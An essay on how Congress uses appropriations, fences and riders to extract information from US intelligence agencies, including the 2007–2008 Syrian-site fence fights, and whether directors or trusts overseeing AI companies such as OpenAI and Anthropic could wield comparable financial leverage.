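# Control of Money as a Tool of Intelligence Oversight, and Whether Overseers of AI Companies Could Have an Equivalent

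## Who pays for secret agencies and who pays for AI companies

The power of the purse is a legislature's authority to decide whether to spend public money, how much to spend, and on what conditions. In the United States that authority belongs to Congress, and it covers the agencies that spy, intercept communications and run covert operations abroad. These agencies work in secret, so the members of Congress who oversee them depend on the agencies for much of what they know. Congress can use its control of money as leverage, by refusing or suspending an agency's funds until the agency hands over information it has withheld.

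An overseer is a person or body that checks an organisation it does not run, such as a congressional committee, a board of directors, a trust or a regulator. Overseers of companies that build advanced AI are in a similar position to those of secret agencies. The company holds the test results, incident records and internal arguments over whether a model is ready for release, and a director or trustee who wants them usually has to ask the people whose work is in question. Whether such an overseer could use money the way Congress does depends a good deal on who pays for the organisation.

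### How an intelligence agency gets its money

The US Constitution forbids anyone to draw money from the Treasury without an appropriation, a law that provides money an agency may legally spend. *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* (Stiff, 2020), a study for Congress's in-house research service, describes Congress's exclusive access to the purse as the rule's striking feature. Legislatures had less control under older arrangements. Eighteenth-century English monarchs kept some hereditary revenue, by then small, and Parliament could grant them larger revenues for a whole reign. The kings of France had permanent sources of revenue, which allowed them to rule between 1614 and 1789 without convening the Estates General, the assembly that had granted those sources.

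Several statutes keep American agencies out of that position. The Miscellaneous Receipts Act requires an agency that receives money for the government to deposit it in the Treasury, so the agency cannot fund itself from its own earnings. The Purpose Statute limits each appropriation to the purposes for which Congress made it, and the Antideficiency Act forbids an agency to exceed its budget or break a condition attached to it. Congress has to legislate any exception. For example, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a provision that would let the National Reconnaissance Office, the spy satellite agency, in limited circumstances use money from outside the appropriations process for certain arrangements with foreign countries.

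Congress normally acts twice before an agency spends anything. It first passes an authorization, which permits a programme and caps its funding, and then an appropriation, which provides the money. If Congress authorizes $10 million for a programme and appropriates $6 million, the agency has $6 million to spend. If Congress appropriates nothing, the programme is permitted but has no money.

House and Senate rules set this order, but they are enforced only when a member objects and the chamber upholds the objection. Congress often skips the authorization step. Stiff cites an estimate that for fiscal 2020 it appropriated $332 billion for purposes whose 1,046 authorizations had already expired.

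The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* explains that the National Security Act of 1947 provides for Congress to authorize specific intelligence activities, whereas a general authorization may be enough for other departments. When no intelligence authorization bill became law for several years before 2009, the appropriations committees got around this requirement by putting a "specific authorization" clause in their own bill. The Belfer Center's *The Congressional Authorization and Appropriation Processes*, a 2009 Harvard memo, describes this as the loss of a critical oversight tool for the committees that write the authorization bill.

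The Senate created its intelligence committee in 1976 and the House created its own in 1977, after revelations of domestic surveillance and of CIA activities in Chile. They share oversight of the intelligence budget with other committees, partly because the budget has two parts. The National Intelligence Program pays for intelligence that serves policymakers across the government and funds the CIA in full. The Military Intelligence Program pays for intelligence that serves military operations.

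| | National Intelligence Program | Military Intelligence Program |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization, House | House Intelligence Committee | House Intelligence and Armed Services Committees |
| Authorization, Senate | Senate Intelligence Committee | Senate Armed Services Committee |
| Appropriation, both chambers | Mainly the defense subcommittees of the Appropriations Committees | Defense subcommittees of the Appropriations Committees |

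So the committees that specialise in intelligence do not provide the money, and the subcommittees that provide it spend most of their time on the rest of the defense budget. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 considered this a serious weakness and proposed letting the intelligence committees provide the money too. "The budget is where you have power," said Lee Hamilton, one of the commission's two leaders. Opponents replied that the change would concentrate too much power in one place and cut intelligence programmes off from the military operations they support. Congress never adopted the proposal. In 2004 the Senate voted for a smaller reform, an appropriations subcommittee devoted to intelligence. The defense subcommittee opposed it because it stood to lose jurisdiction, and the Senate never set up the new subcommittee.

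### The classified annex and the size of the budget

An intelligence authorization bill contains almost no dollar amounts. They are in a classified annex that the committee prepares alongside its public report. The annex contains a Schedule of Authorizations, which lists what each activity may receive. The bill incorporates this schedule by reference, and once the bill passes, the schedule has the force of public law although the public cannot read it. The appropriations committees and the President receive the annex, and any senator may review it under the Senate's rules for handling such material. The appropriation is just as opaque, since most of the intelligence budget is a lump sum inside the much larger defense appropriations bill.

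The committees see far more than the public does. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), each year the agencies send them classified budget justification books that explain and defend the details of every programme in the National Intelligence Program. The agencies therefore disclose some information just by requesting money, even if no one threatens to refuse it.

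The law makes the total budget public. In April 2026 the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the agencies, announced a request of $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program for fiscal 2027, the same as the previous year's request, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026). The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* lists another $50.0 billion for the military programme, up from $33.6 billion. Congress may provide more or less than requested. For fiscal 2025 the administration asked for $73.4 billion for the national programme, and Congress appropriated $73.3 billion, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025).

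The closeness of those last two figures is weak evidence of how hard Congress bargained. The total could stay level while the committees halved one programme, doubled another, or withheld money from a third until they received a report, and nobody outside would know. Any public record of Congress using money against a secret agency is therefore bound to be incomplete.

Agencies sometimes ignore their overseers, and the committees sometimes complain about it publicly. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* says that a working group on lessons from the war in Ukraine, required by an earlier act, did not exist, and that the agencies had been "unresponsive to repeated congressional inquiries" about it. The public text gives the agencies 30 days to set up the group and 60 days to brief the committees. If the committees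 also made funding depend on compliance, they did so in the annex.

### How an AI company gets its money

Management, meaning the chief executive and senior staff, runs a large AI company from day to day. Above it, a board of directors appoints the chief executive and answers for the company as a whole. Two of the leading companies have another body above the board or beside it. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, this body is a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints every member of the company's board and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. A committee of the Foundation governs safety and security practices across the company. In 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano to that committee. He is a researcher who once led OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend.

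Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose members have no financial interest in the company and generally elect a majority of its directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, describes this arrangement and a counterweight to it. Once the sale goes through, a company belonging to the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the vote on most other matters that go to shareholders. Before the sale, the board had seven seats. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted two directors elected by the ordinary shareholders, one elected by the investors with preferred shares, and four seats for the trust, one of them vacant.

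Both companies are public benefit corporations, a legal form that obliges directors to weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Neither the nonprofit nor the trust supplies the company's running budget. That comes from three other groups:

- Investors buy shares. Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI after its reorganisation in October 2025. Anthropic's strategic business partners hold mostly shares without votes.
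- Lenders advance money that the company must repay or, with some kinds of debt, turn into shares.
- Customers pay to use the models, and at Anthropic their payments have grown very fast. Revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, against $1.16 billion a year earlier, as reported by Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*.

Anthropic does not depend on its funders in the ordinary sense, although the same filing shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year. Most of the loss was an accounting charge, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, traces to debt that converts into shares and that grew more valuable as the company did. By his reading, Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in that period and still had about $131 billion of the $141 billion it had ever raised. That $131 billion is roughly what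 the two US intelligence programmes together requested for fiscal 2027. A government agency has to ask Congress for money every year, while a company with this much cash can operate for some time without raising more.

AI companies spend heavily on compute, the computing power they use to train, test and run their models. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion of future leases for compute and infrastructure in Anthropic's filing, and Mowshowitz puts the company's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's cash on hand covers only a fraction of either sum. It will have to get the rest from customers or new funders, and new funders can set terms.

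Inside an AI company, management normally decides how to divide money and compute. The safety teams, which study, test and limit the dangers of the models, get their salaries and compute from the same pool as everyone else. Compute may matter more than money, because a safety team with full salaries but no compute could not run many experiments on a model. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman described years of scarcity in which each team's productivity depended on its share of compute, and said that allocating it caused the most intense conversations inside OpenAI.

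If an intelligence agency refuses to give Congress information, Congress can withhold the agency's appropriation for the next year, and the agency has no lawful substitute for that money. A director or trustee of an AI company has no obvious equivalent when management refuses them information, because the company already has the money or is receiving it from customers who know nothing of the dispute.

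### Three meanings of "control of money"

People who propose financial leverage over AI companies often mean different things by it, and their proposals fail in different ways. Asking who would run short of money if the funding stopped helps distinguish the proposals.

Congress puts pressure on an intelligence agency by limiting the money the agency can spend. It can refuse a sum outright, lock part of a budget until the agency meets a condition (a fence), or forbid or limit a particular use of money (a rider). The pressure works because the agency wants the money and can get it by giving Congress the information it asked for. An overseer of an AI company would have an equivalent power if its refusal left management unable to pay for something they wanted, such as a training run or a new data centre.

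Protecting money for the safety function is a different power from withholding money, because the overseer wants this money to be spent. Threatening to cut it would hurt the teams whose work the overseer relies on, and management might not mind. The overseer needs a guarantee that nobody will divert the funds, which is close to what the Purpose Statute gives a federal programme. AI companies have made promises of this kind, but a promise is weaker than a statute. Fortune (2024) reported, for example, that OpenAI's best-known safety team drew its compute from a regular company budget that was reassessed every quarter.

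Protected compute for safety research also has to be taken from other uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among safety research, customers and capability research, the work that makes models more powerful. In the model, whether the company loses less by taking compute from customers or from capability research depends on how much customers stand to gain when the capability research is complete. Even a generous guarantee of compute would not by itself keep the board informed, because a safety team can have plenty of compute and still have no right to show a director what it found.

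Overseers also need funding of their own. Congressional committees need staff who can read a budget justification book and notice what is missing from it. The Senate's 2004 resolution provided for each member of its intelligence committee to have a dedicated staff member, but as of 2018 members of the House committee had no such arrangement. This funding does not compel anyone to disclose anything, but it determines whether overseers can use what they receive and risk being unpopular.

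The two AI companies handle this last point in nearly opposite ways. The OpenAI Foundation owned 26% of the company at the October 2025 reorganisation, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and it has a right to significantly more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The Foundation is wealthy, but its wealth depends on the company's value, so holding back a profitable model could cost it a great deal. Anthropic's trust holds a class of stock with no economic rights. Its trustees lose nothing on that stock if the company grows more slowly, but the stock also gives them no income to hire staff.

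## Fences, riders, refusals of money and budget briefings

Congress can restrict an intelligence agency's money in several ways, which put different kinds of pressure on the agency. Only a fence lets the agency recover the money by handing over information.

### How the tools differ

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, explained fences to its staff in *SID's Interactions with Congress* (2003), a newsletter item that Edward Snowden leaked. When Congress fences NSA money, the agency cannot spend it until it meets requirements Congress has set. If the requirement is a report, the agency can release the money whenever it likes by delivering one. For example, a bill before the House of Representatives in the 118th Congress (2023–2024) had a section limiting funds for the Director of National Intelligence's office "pending submission of information" about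 staffing.

| Tool | What happens to the money | How the agency gets to spend it |
|---|---|---|
| Fence | Part of the budget stays locked | It meets the condition, for example by delivering a report |
| Rider | The agency has it but may not use it for a stated purpose | It spends the money on something else |
| Refusal | The agency never receives it | It persuades Congress to provide it in a later bill |
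| Floor or earmark | The agency must keep it for a stated purpose | It spends the money on that purpose |

A rider only forbids an agency to spend money on a particular activity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Congress Bars Removal of Intelligence Spending from DoD Budget* quotes one from a 2013 spending bill, which forbade any use of funds to separate the national intelligence budget from the defense budget. Officials could not have lifted that ban by giving Congress information. Budget lawyers also use "rider" for any condition in an appropriations act, which can include a fence.

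Section titles don't always show whether a provision is a fence or a flat prohibition. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) uses "limitation on use" for a flat prohibition on spending certain money on joint analytic work with research centres that take funds from most foreign governments. The House section on staffing was also called a "limitation". The word "until" or "pending" in the provision is a better sign of a fence.

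Refusing money outright removes it from the budget. NSA staff distinguished a cut "with prejudice", which the agency must take from a named project, from a cut "without prejudice", which it can take from elsewhere. Congress can punish an agency with either kind, but neither kind gives the agency a way to keep the money by doing something in return. *The Agency and Hill*, a CIA history of the agency's relations with Congress, describes an example from January 1964. Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Senate's CIA subcommittees, thought the House had been giving the agency everything it wanted. He suggested a cut "just to let you know that Congress is around", and the agency lost $25 million. Russell had not asked for any document that the agency could have handed over in exchange for the money.

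A spending floor or earmark benefits the agency, or at least one of its programmes. Stiff cites an $8 billion appropriation for immigration enforcement, of which at least $6 million had to go to enforcing laws against forced child labour. Officials sometimes call protected money "fenced" too, which is confusing because NSA staff use the word for money the agency itself is barred from using. In the mid-1980s Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director, proposed moving the intelligence budget into a "fenced" account that would be exempt from across-the-board cuts.

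### Section 3094, clause by clause

Many of these controls rest on section 3094 of title 50 of the US Code, *Funding of intelligence activities*. Under this section, an intelligence agency may spend appropriated money on an activity only if Congress "specifically authorized" the money for that activity or if one of a few exceptions applies. Congress enacted the core of the section in December 1985 and added the rule on covert action in 1991.

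That phrase ordinarily means that the activity and its cost appeared in a formal budget request, and that Congress both authorized and appropriated money for it. If the two amounts differ, the agency can spend only the smaller one. For example, if Congress authorizes $6 million and appropriates $10 million, the agency can spend $6 million. NSA staff called the remaining $4 million "A not A", for "appropriated not authorized". Money that was authorized but not appropriated was called "hollow authority".

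This gives the intelligence committees a stronger hand than their lack of control over appropriations would suggest. They cannot provide money, but they can make money that others have provided unusable. It also means that an agency normally has to tell Congress about an activity before it can lawfully pay for it. (Congress can also fund something nobody requested, provided it authorizes and appropriates the money specifically.)

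However, Congress decides how demanding the rule is. According to Grimmett's *Intelligence Authorization Legislation* (2012), one-sentence catch-all provisions satisfied the requirement during the years without an intelligence authorization bill, which lasted until October 2010. Such a provision authorizes everything at once, so the intelligence committees can't use it to single out an activity.

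The exceptions in clause (a) let an agency spend without specific authorization, but the main ones require it to notify Congress:

- The CIA can draw on its Reserve for Contingencies, a fund for needs it did not foresee, if its director has notified the intelligence and appropriations committees of both chambers.
- An agency can use money that Congress authorized for a different activity if the new activity has a higher priority and the change meets an emergent need, improves effectiveness or increases efficiency. The responsible official, such as the Director of National Intelligence, must notify the same committees.

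A further provision leaves alone the ordinary arrangements by which federal agencies buy goods and services from each other.

Notice of withdrawals from the reserve has a longer history. The CIA often used the reserve for covert actions that it had not anticipated in its budget, so the committees could tell from a withdrawal that something was under way. In 1965 Carl Hayden, who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, asked to be told within 48 hours whenever the President's budget office approved a withdrawal. The CIA agreed, partly because Hayden was not asking for a right to refuse withdrawals. In 1982 some members of the House Intelligence Committee proposed cutting and restricting the reserve because they were uneasy about how the CIA was using it. They settled for a promise from its director, William Casey, to notify them before each withdrawal.

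Under clause (b) of section 3094, an agency may not use any funds for an intelligence activity for which Congress has denied funds, so it cannot revive a rejected operation by moving money from elsewhere. In 1977, before Congress enacted this rule, the new Senate Intelligence Committee eliminated the money for two small covert programmes that the President had approved. CIA officials went to the staff of the appropriations committees and got the money restored, although the appropriators took the same amount out of the reserve.

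Clause (c) bars every part of the government from spending money on a covert action until the President has issued a finding, a formal determination that the operation is necessary. Congress first imposed this requirement in the Hughes-Ryan amendment of 1974, which, according to Wikipedia's *Hughes–Ryan Amendment*, barred the use of appropriated funds for covert actions by the CIA or the Defense Department until the President issued a finding. The President also had to report the operation to Congress. Hughes-Ryan was in effect a permanent fence around the whole covert-action budget. Congress did not need to renew it each year or pick a sum, and no operation could lawfully begin unless the President took responsibility for it.

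The 1991 version is broader because it covers money "otherwise available" to an agency as well as money Congress appropriated. The same law defined covert action and required written notice to the intelligence committees. The Belfer Center describes these changes as a response to the Iran-Contra scandal, in which officials secretly sold arms to Iran and sent some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. Under clause (d), also from 1991, an agency may spend other money from outside appropriations only on activities that it reports to the committees, under procedures agreed with them.

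Under clause (c), the bar on spending lifts when the President signs the finding, whether or not the committees have seen it. The duty to tell them comes from the neighbouring section 3093, so a President who signed a finding and delayed telling Congress would break that duty but not the spending rule.

### What Congress learns in an ordinary budget year

Most of what the committees learn through the budget comes to them without anyone withholding money. The Director of National Intelligence drafts the national programme's budget, and an under secretary of defense drafts the military one. Both budgets go to the Office of Management and Budget, the President's budget office, which sends them to Congress with the justification books.

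NSA's *The Power of the Purse Strings* (2006) describes how budget staff produced one of these books. They collected costs and justifications for every programme in a consistent format, for delivery on the first Monday in February. Earlier editions had run to well over 700 pages and taken several months to produce. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agency Budgets Revealed in Washington Post*, the classified budget documents that Snowden leaked for fiscal 2013 included each agency's budget, spending by programme area and the size of the workforce. They showed a request of about $2.6 billion for covert action and $387 million for open-source intelligence.

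Committees also use briefings and questions. In May 2003, two months after the invasion of Iraq, committee staff asked how the NSA was supporting the war and whether it was letting analysts at other agencies see its raw intercepts. They also asked about Trailblazer, a programme to modernise its systems. Investigators for the House Appropriations Committee were separately comparing the costs and benefits of the NSA's collection programmes. These questions had little to do with budget figures, but a committee deciding how much to spend on a programme can reasonably ask what it does and whether it works.

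Mary Sturtevant, who reviewed the CIA's budget for the Senate Intelligence Committee, described the work from the committee's side in *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence: One Perspective* (1992). Staff learned mainly from briefings, the justification book and written "questions for the record". They looked for what Sturtevant called seams, where two agencies were paying for the same thing or neither was paying for something necessary. Staff liked to ask programme managers whether they knew of a similar programme at another agency, and the managers usually didn't. The committee could learn things an agency did not know because its staff could see every agency's budget, not just one.

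After the briefings, each committee marks up the request, deciding whether to raise, lower or keep each programme's amount. The two chambers then reconcile their versions. Managers have good reason to be forthcoming at this stage, even with a friendly committee. In 1966 the appropriations subcommittees gave the CIA only half of a supplementary request, mostly for operations in South Vietnam and the Dominican Republic. The agency's legislative counsel was still pleased, because the members now understood its budget better than ever and, the counsel thought, would be more inclined to support it in future.

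The committees put their decisions in the classified annex, along with directions to the agencies, such as an order to produce a study or brief members on a programme. The schedule of amounts is law, but a direction that appears only in a committee report is not binding. An agency that ignores one still risks trouble in next year's budget. NSA staff associated fences with what they called "Congressional Directed Actions", and a fence is one way to put financial pressure on an agency to follow such a direction.

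Agencies ask to move money during the year as plans change. They always need authority in law to transfer money from one appropriation account to another. They can reprogram money within an account without such authority, unless Congress has said otherwise. Congress usually restricts reprogramming through a "report-and-wait" provision, which requires the agency to notify the committees and then wait for a set time. Section 3094 adds a notice requirement for intelligence. From these notices, the committees learn which programmes have run into difficulty or become more urgent since February, often before they would have thought to ask.

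All this produces a good deal of information, but with gaps. Sturtevant wrote that staff were "especially reliant on information provided by the very Community we hope to oversee". By Sturtevant's count, about a dozen full-time budget staff across the intelligence and appropriations committees reviewed the work of tens of thousands of people, usually with one chance a year to examine a programme. They focused mostly on new proposals, so long-running programmes escaped scrutiny. In 1975 the staff of the Church Committee, the Senate's investigation of intelligence abuses, found that the CIA's budget submissions left out the options the executive branch had considered and performance data, especially on covert action. They concluded that Congress was not getting enough information to make accurate or timely judgments about CIA funding.

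The process also does not work if the overseers are not interested. In 1959 the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, repeatedly asked Senate leaders for a hearing on the agency's budget, at one point for "just five minutes", and could not get one. A year later Clarence Cannon, the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, questioned Dulles for seven hours, after warning that the director would "catch hell" for withholding anything relevant. The Senate and the House had the same power over the CIA's money, but Cannon got much more out of it because he asked questions.

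Agencies also use budget requests to argue for money, so they have little reason to volunteer information about operations that went badly or broke the law. If an agency refuses to provide that information when asked, the committee may need to fence some of its funds until it does.

### Why an agency cannot simply spend fenced money

The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to spend more than the amount "available" in an appropriation. The Justice Department and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, both take "available" to mean legally available. If an appropriations act provides $400 million but bars spending $100 million of it until a report arrives, an official who spends more than $300 million before then breaks the law.

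GAO and the Justice Department disagree about conditions that Congress puts in a law other than the one that provided the money. GAO treats money as unavailable if any statute forbids its use, while the Justice Department considers only the act that provided it. Stiff discusses this as a general problem of budget law, but it matters particularly for intelligence, because the intelligence committees write the authorization bill and not the appropriation. On the Justice Department's view, spending against a fence in an authorization act would violate the fence, and perhaps section 3094, but would not trigger the Antideficiency Act or its penalties. The committees can avoid the problem by getting the appropriators to repeat the fence in their own bill or incorporate it by reference.

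The head of the agency must report a violation of the Act immediately to the President and Congress. The responsible official faces discipline up to dismissal, and for a knowing and willful violation a fine of up to $5,000, two years in prison, or both. The discipline is usually a reprimand or less, and as of 2020 nobody appeared to have been prosecuted under the Act. Officials therefore probably respect a fence because they would have to report a violation to Congress, which decides their next budget, rather than because they fear prison.

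Congress also has to word the condition carefully. The Justice Department and GAO accept provisions that make an agency report and wait, but reject those that require a committee's approval, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can control such decisions only by passing a law. The same reasoning would seem to rule out a fence that withholds money until a committee declares itself satisfied. A fence that ends when the agency delivers its report is safer legally, but the agency can then submit a thin report and still receive the money.

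Presidents have a broader objection to conditions. The executive branch generally concedes that Congress may refuse to fund a programme, but not that it may fund one on terms that take away the President's constitutional powers. The Justice Department made this argument in a 1986 opinion about when the President had to notify Congress of intelligence activities, and could well repeat it if Congress used a fence to demand details of a covert action. When the department considers a condition unconstitutional, it may advise the agency to spend the money and disregard the condition. A refusal is therefore harder to challenge than a fence, although it is less effective at getting information.

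### A worked example

The following example is invented. An agency has a $400 million programme, and Congress fences 25% of it until the agency explains why an earlier operation failed. The agency's managers could refuse. They think there is a 50% chance that the fence would then hold and they would lose the $100 million. Otherwise Congress would back down and release it. The expected cost of refusing is:

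$400 million × 25% × 50% = $50 million

The managers will hand over the explanation only if they value what they would lose by doing so at less than $50 million. Disclosure might embarrass them, endanger a source or lead to the loss of another programme. Suppose the explanation would reveal serious problems in a separate $80 million programme, and the managers see a 75% chance that Congress would cancel it. Their expected loss from disclosure is $60 million, so they do better to refuse. A fence that would easily secure a routine report may therefore fail to secure the information the committee most needs.

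Fencing more money does not necessarily help. If Congress fenced all $400 million, the programme would stop, so the managers might reckon that Congress had only a 10% chance of holding out. Their expected cost of refusing would then be $40 million, less than with the smaller fence.

A fence can also take months to have an effect. If the programme spends evenly through the year, the unfenced $300 million lasts nine months. Unless the managers had contracts to sign earlier, they could delay the explanation until the summer without running short of money, and the committee would go without it for most of the year.

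The committee also stands to lose from a fence, because it funded the programme and presumably wants the work done. Suppose it values the suspended work at $100 million and sees a 50% chance that the agency will give in if the fence stays up. If the agency gives in, the committee gets both the explanation and the work; otherwise it gets neither. Ignoring losses from delay, holding out makes sense only if the explanation is worth more than $100 million to the committee. If the chance of the agency giving in is only 25%, that threshold rises to $300 million.

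The agency can also make a rough version of this calculation. If it knows that the committee badly wants the work, it will expect the committee to lift the fence, and CIA budget history gives it some reason to. Congress increased the CIA's budget in all but a few of the agency's first 57 years, and committee leaders usually defended the budget once they had settled on a figure.

A committee can gain leverage by withholding money that an agency's managers value more than the committee does. Suspending a satellite programme would hurt the committee as well as the agency. Suspending part of a director's office budget would do less damage to intelligence work and would affect people close to those deciding whether to release the information. The House provision on the Director of National Intelligence's office had this advantage, whether or not its drafters chose the target for that reason.

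## Whether withholding money has produced access

The intelligence committees have seldom publicly tried to obtain information by withholding money, and their best-documented attempt never became law. The armed services committees got further in 2025, when Congress enacted a conditional hold on part of the defense secretary's travel budget.

### Hamilton's advice to the Senate committee

The best-known argument for withholding money comes from a hearing on November 13, 2007, printed in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence Activities* (2009). The chairman, Jay Rockefeller, opened by complaining that for five years after the September 11 attacks, the Bush administration had refused to tell most members of the committee about the NSA's warrantless surveillance or the CIA's secret prisons. It had briefed only the "gang of eight", the leaders of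 the two chambers and of the two intelligence committees, and had forbidden them to discuss the briefings with colleagues or staff. He said hundreds if not thousands of executive branch employees knew about the same programmes. The week before the hearing, officials familiar with the CIA programme had arrived to answer the staff's questions and then received orders to go back to the airport.

Lee Hamilton, who had once chaired the House Intelligence Committee, replied that this fight was 30 or 40 years old and that the committee had fought it every week. He knew of one remedy: "If you don't give us this information, you're not going to get the money." Tim Roemer, another former member of the committee, said in a written statement that intelligence overseers in particular depend on control of money because secrecy keeps most outside experts from helping them and stops them from turning public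 opinion against an agency. A committee that finds waste in an education programme, by contrast, can tell the press.

Hamilton's testimony is an experienced overseer's opinion about what would work, and it included no example of the remedy working. Hamilton recalled from chairing the House committee that the agencies often bypassed it and gave its chairman no particular attention "because they knew they didn't have to". Hamilton coped by staying close to the chairmen of the Appropriations Committee and its defense subcommittee and trying to persuade them.

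Senator Dianne Feinstein doubted that Congress would carry out a threat to withhold money. "When push comes to shove, that budget's going to get passed," she said. She proposed specialised subcommittees that would investigate long before the vote.

Senators at the hearing also described getting information without using their control of budgets. Christopher Bond, the vice chairman, said that during 2007 the committee had greatly expanded its members' and staff's access to the most sensitive programmes. Ron Wyden had questioned senior FBI officials until they admitted filling only two of the 24 senior analyst posts that Congress had created. Hamilton's "only one tool" was therefore an exaggeration, although the access Bond described had taken years of persistence and the information Wyden obtained was not very secret.

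### Section 328 and the Syrian site

On September 6, 2007, Israel bombed a site in Syria where, according to American intelligence, the Syrians had been building a secret nuclear facility. The chairman and the senior Republican of the House Intelligence Committee asked the President to brief every member about it. By December the administration had still not done so, and negotiators from the two chambers put a fence into the intelligence authorization bill for fiscal 2008.

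The fence was section 328 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2008* (2008). It capped spending by one "expenditure center" at 30% of its authorized funds until the administration had fully informed every member of both intelligence committees, not just their leaders, about the site. The briefing had to cover any North Koreans, Iranians or other foreigners there, and any intelligence that a foreign country had supplied.

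The bill identified the expenditure center only by a page number in a budget justification book. Outsiders therefore know that the fence would have withheld 70% of a programme's money, but not which programme or how many dollars.

Section 314 of the same bill contained a more routine fence. If the cost of a major system, such as a satellite, rose by at least 25%, the Director of National Intelligence had to certify to the committees that the system was essential and that no cheaper alternative would do as well. If the Director did not do so within 60 days, the agency could not commit money to the system's major contracts. The committees expected to need this kind of explanation repeatedly, whereas section 328 concerned one secret that the President was already refusing to share.

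Secrecy News, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), reviewed past legislation and found that the intelligence committees had not used their authorization power this way before under President Bush. A former staffer could not remember them ever doing so, although other committees often made money depend on receiving reports. This is one person's memory, and it seems to conflict with the 2003 NSA newsletter, which explained fences to employees as a normal part of dealing with Congress. Both accounts could be true if the NSA's fences came from other committees or were in classified annexes. The 2007 fence may have been new because it was public and covered information that a President had decided to withhold.

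The staffer thought Hamilton's testimony had prompted the change, and *Secrecy News* quoted Bond's reply at the hearing that Hamilton had offered "a game-changing scenario". The transcript only partly supports this account. Bond did mention withholding money, but he used the phrase after several paragraphs about a plan to let the committee's budget experts draft the intelligence part of the appropriation. The amendment came from Pete Hoekstra, a former chairman of the House committee and a Republican like the President. Hoekstra may have taken the idea from Hamilton, but he could equally have run out of patience after three months of unanswered requests.

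The administration objected immediately. The White House's *Statement of Administration Policy* of December 11, 2007, threatened a veto of the bill and singled out section 328 as an attempt to use the power of the purse to get around the executive's control of "extraordinarily sensitive information". It added that the expenditure center was critical to intelligence work, including the fight against terrorism. The two sides also disagreed about whether section 502 of the National Security Act already required the administration to inform the full committees. The negotiators believed it did.

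President Bush vetoed the bill on March 8, 2008. In *Message to the House of Representatives Returning Without Approval*, Bush (2008) objected most strongly to a provision restricting the CIA to the interrogation methods in the Army's field manual. He also criticised a new inspector general, Senate confirmation for two agency heads, and two demands for information, one about interrogation and the other for a list of the most restricted programmes. He did not mention section 328. A general complaint about provisions requiring protected information might have covered it, but his other objections gave him ample reason to veto the bill.

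Three days later the House failed to override the veto, by 225 votes to 188 (Los Angeles Times, *Waterboarding ban fails in House*). Supporters needed 276 votes, two-thirds of those cast, and were 51 short. The House therefore sustained the veto and rejected the bill (Congressional Record, 2008), so Section 328 never withheld any money.

Members of the House committee got their briefing the following month anyway. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2009* (2008), a report on the next year's bill, states that after eight months of requests, the President sent briefers only hours before a "highly-orchestrated public roll-out" of the same intelligence. The administration had already told foreign governments about it. The committee called the delay inexcusable and a violation of the National Security Act.

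Although the information arrived, it is hard to count this as a success for the fence, which had failed by March 11. The briefing came later, when the administration wanted to publish. The earlier threat may have added a little pressure, but the committee did not credit it with any effect. The delay also made the briefing less useful. The committee thought the intelligence had significant consequences for American policy towards North Korea and the Middle East, but its members were briefed only a few hours before the press and could do little in that time.

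### The fiscal 2009 bill and covert action

The committee responded with a much larger fence. Under section 105 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2009*, agencies could spend no more than 25% of the national programme's covert-action money until the administration had briefed every member of both intelligence committees on all covert actions authorized as of April 24, 2008, the day the administration made the Syrian intelligence public.

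The share of money withheld rose only from 70% to 75%, but the restriction now covered all covert action instead of one budget line. The fiscal 2009 covert-action budget is secret, but 75% of the leaked fiscal 2013 request would be about $1.95 billion.

Besides withholding money, the bill would have changed the permanent law on briefings, according to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence. For intelligence activities other than covert action, every committee member would receive the information unless the President asked in writing to limit access and gave extraordinary reasons. The committee also voted 17 to 4 for a clause on late briefings about North Korea and China. If officials told either government something before telling Congress, the later notice to Congress would not count as keeping the committees informed.

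The White House threatened another veto. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2008), dated July 16, welcomed a few provisions that the administration had requested but opposed the bill as a whole. The White House objected to section 105, which would have withheld 75% of covert-action money, because the law expressly allows a President to give limited notice in exceptional cases (quoted in FAS's *White House Threatens Veto of Intelligence Bill*). This was a better argument than the one it had made against section 328. In 2007 the committee could plausibly say that it was enforcing a duty the administration already had, but with section 105 it demanded that every member learn of operations that the law sometimes lets a President disclose to only a few leaders.

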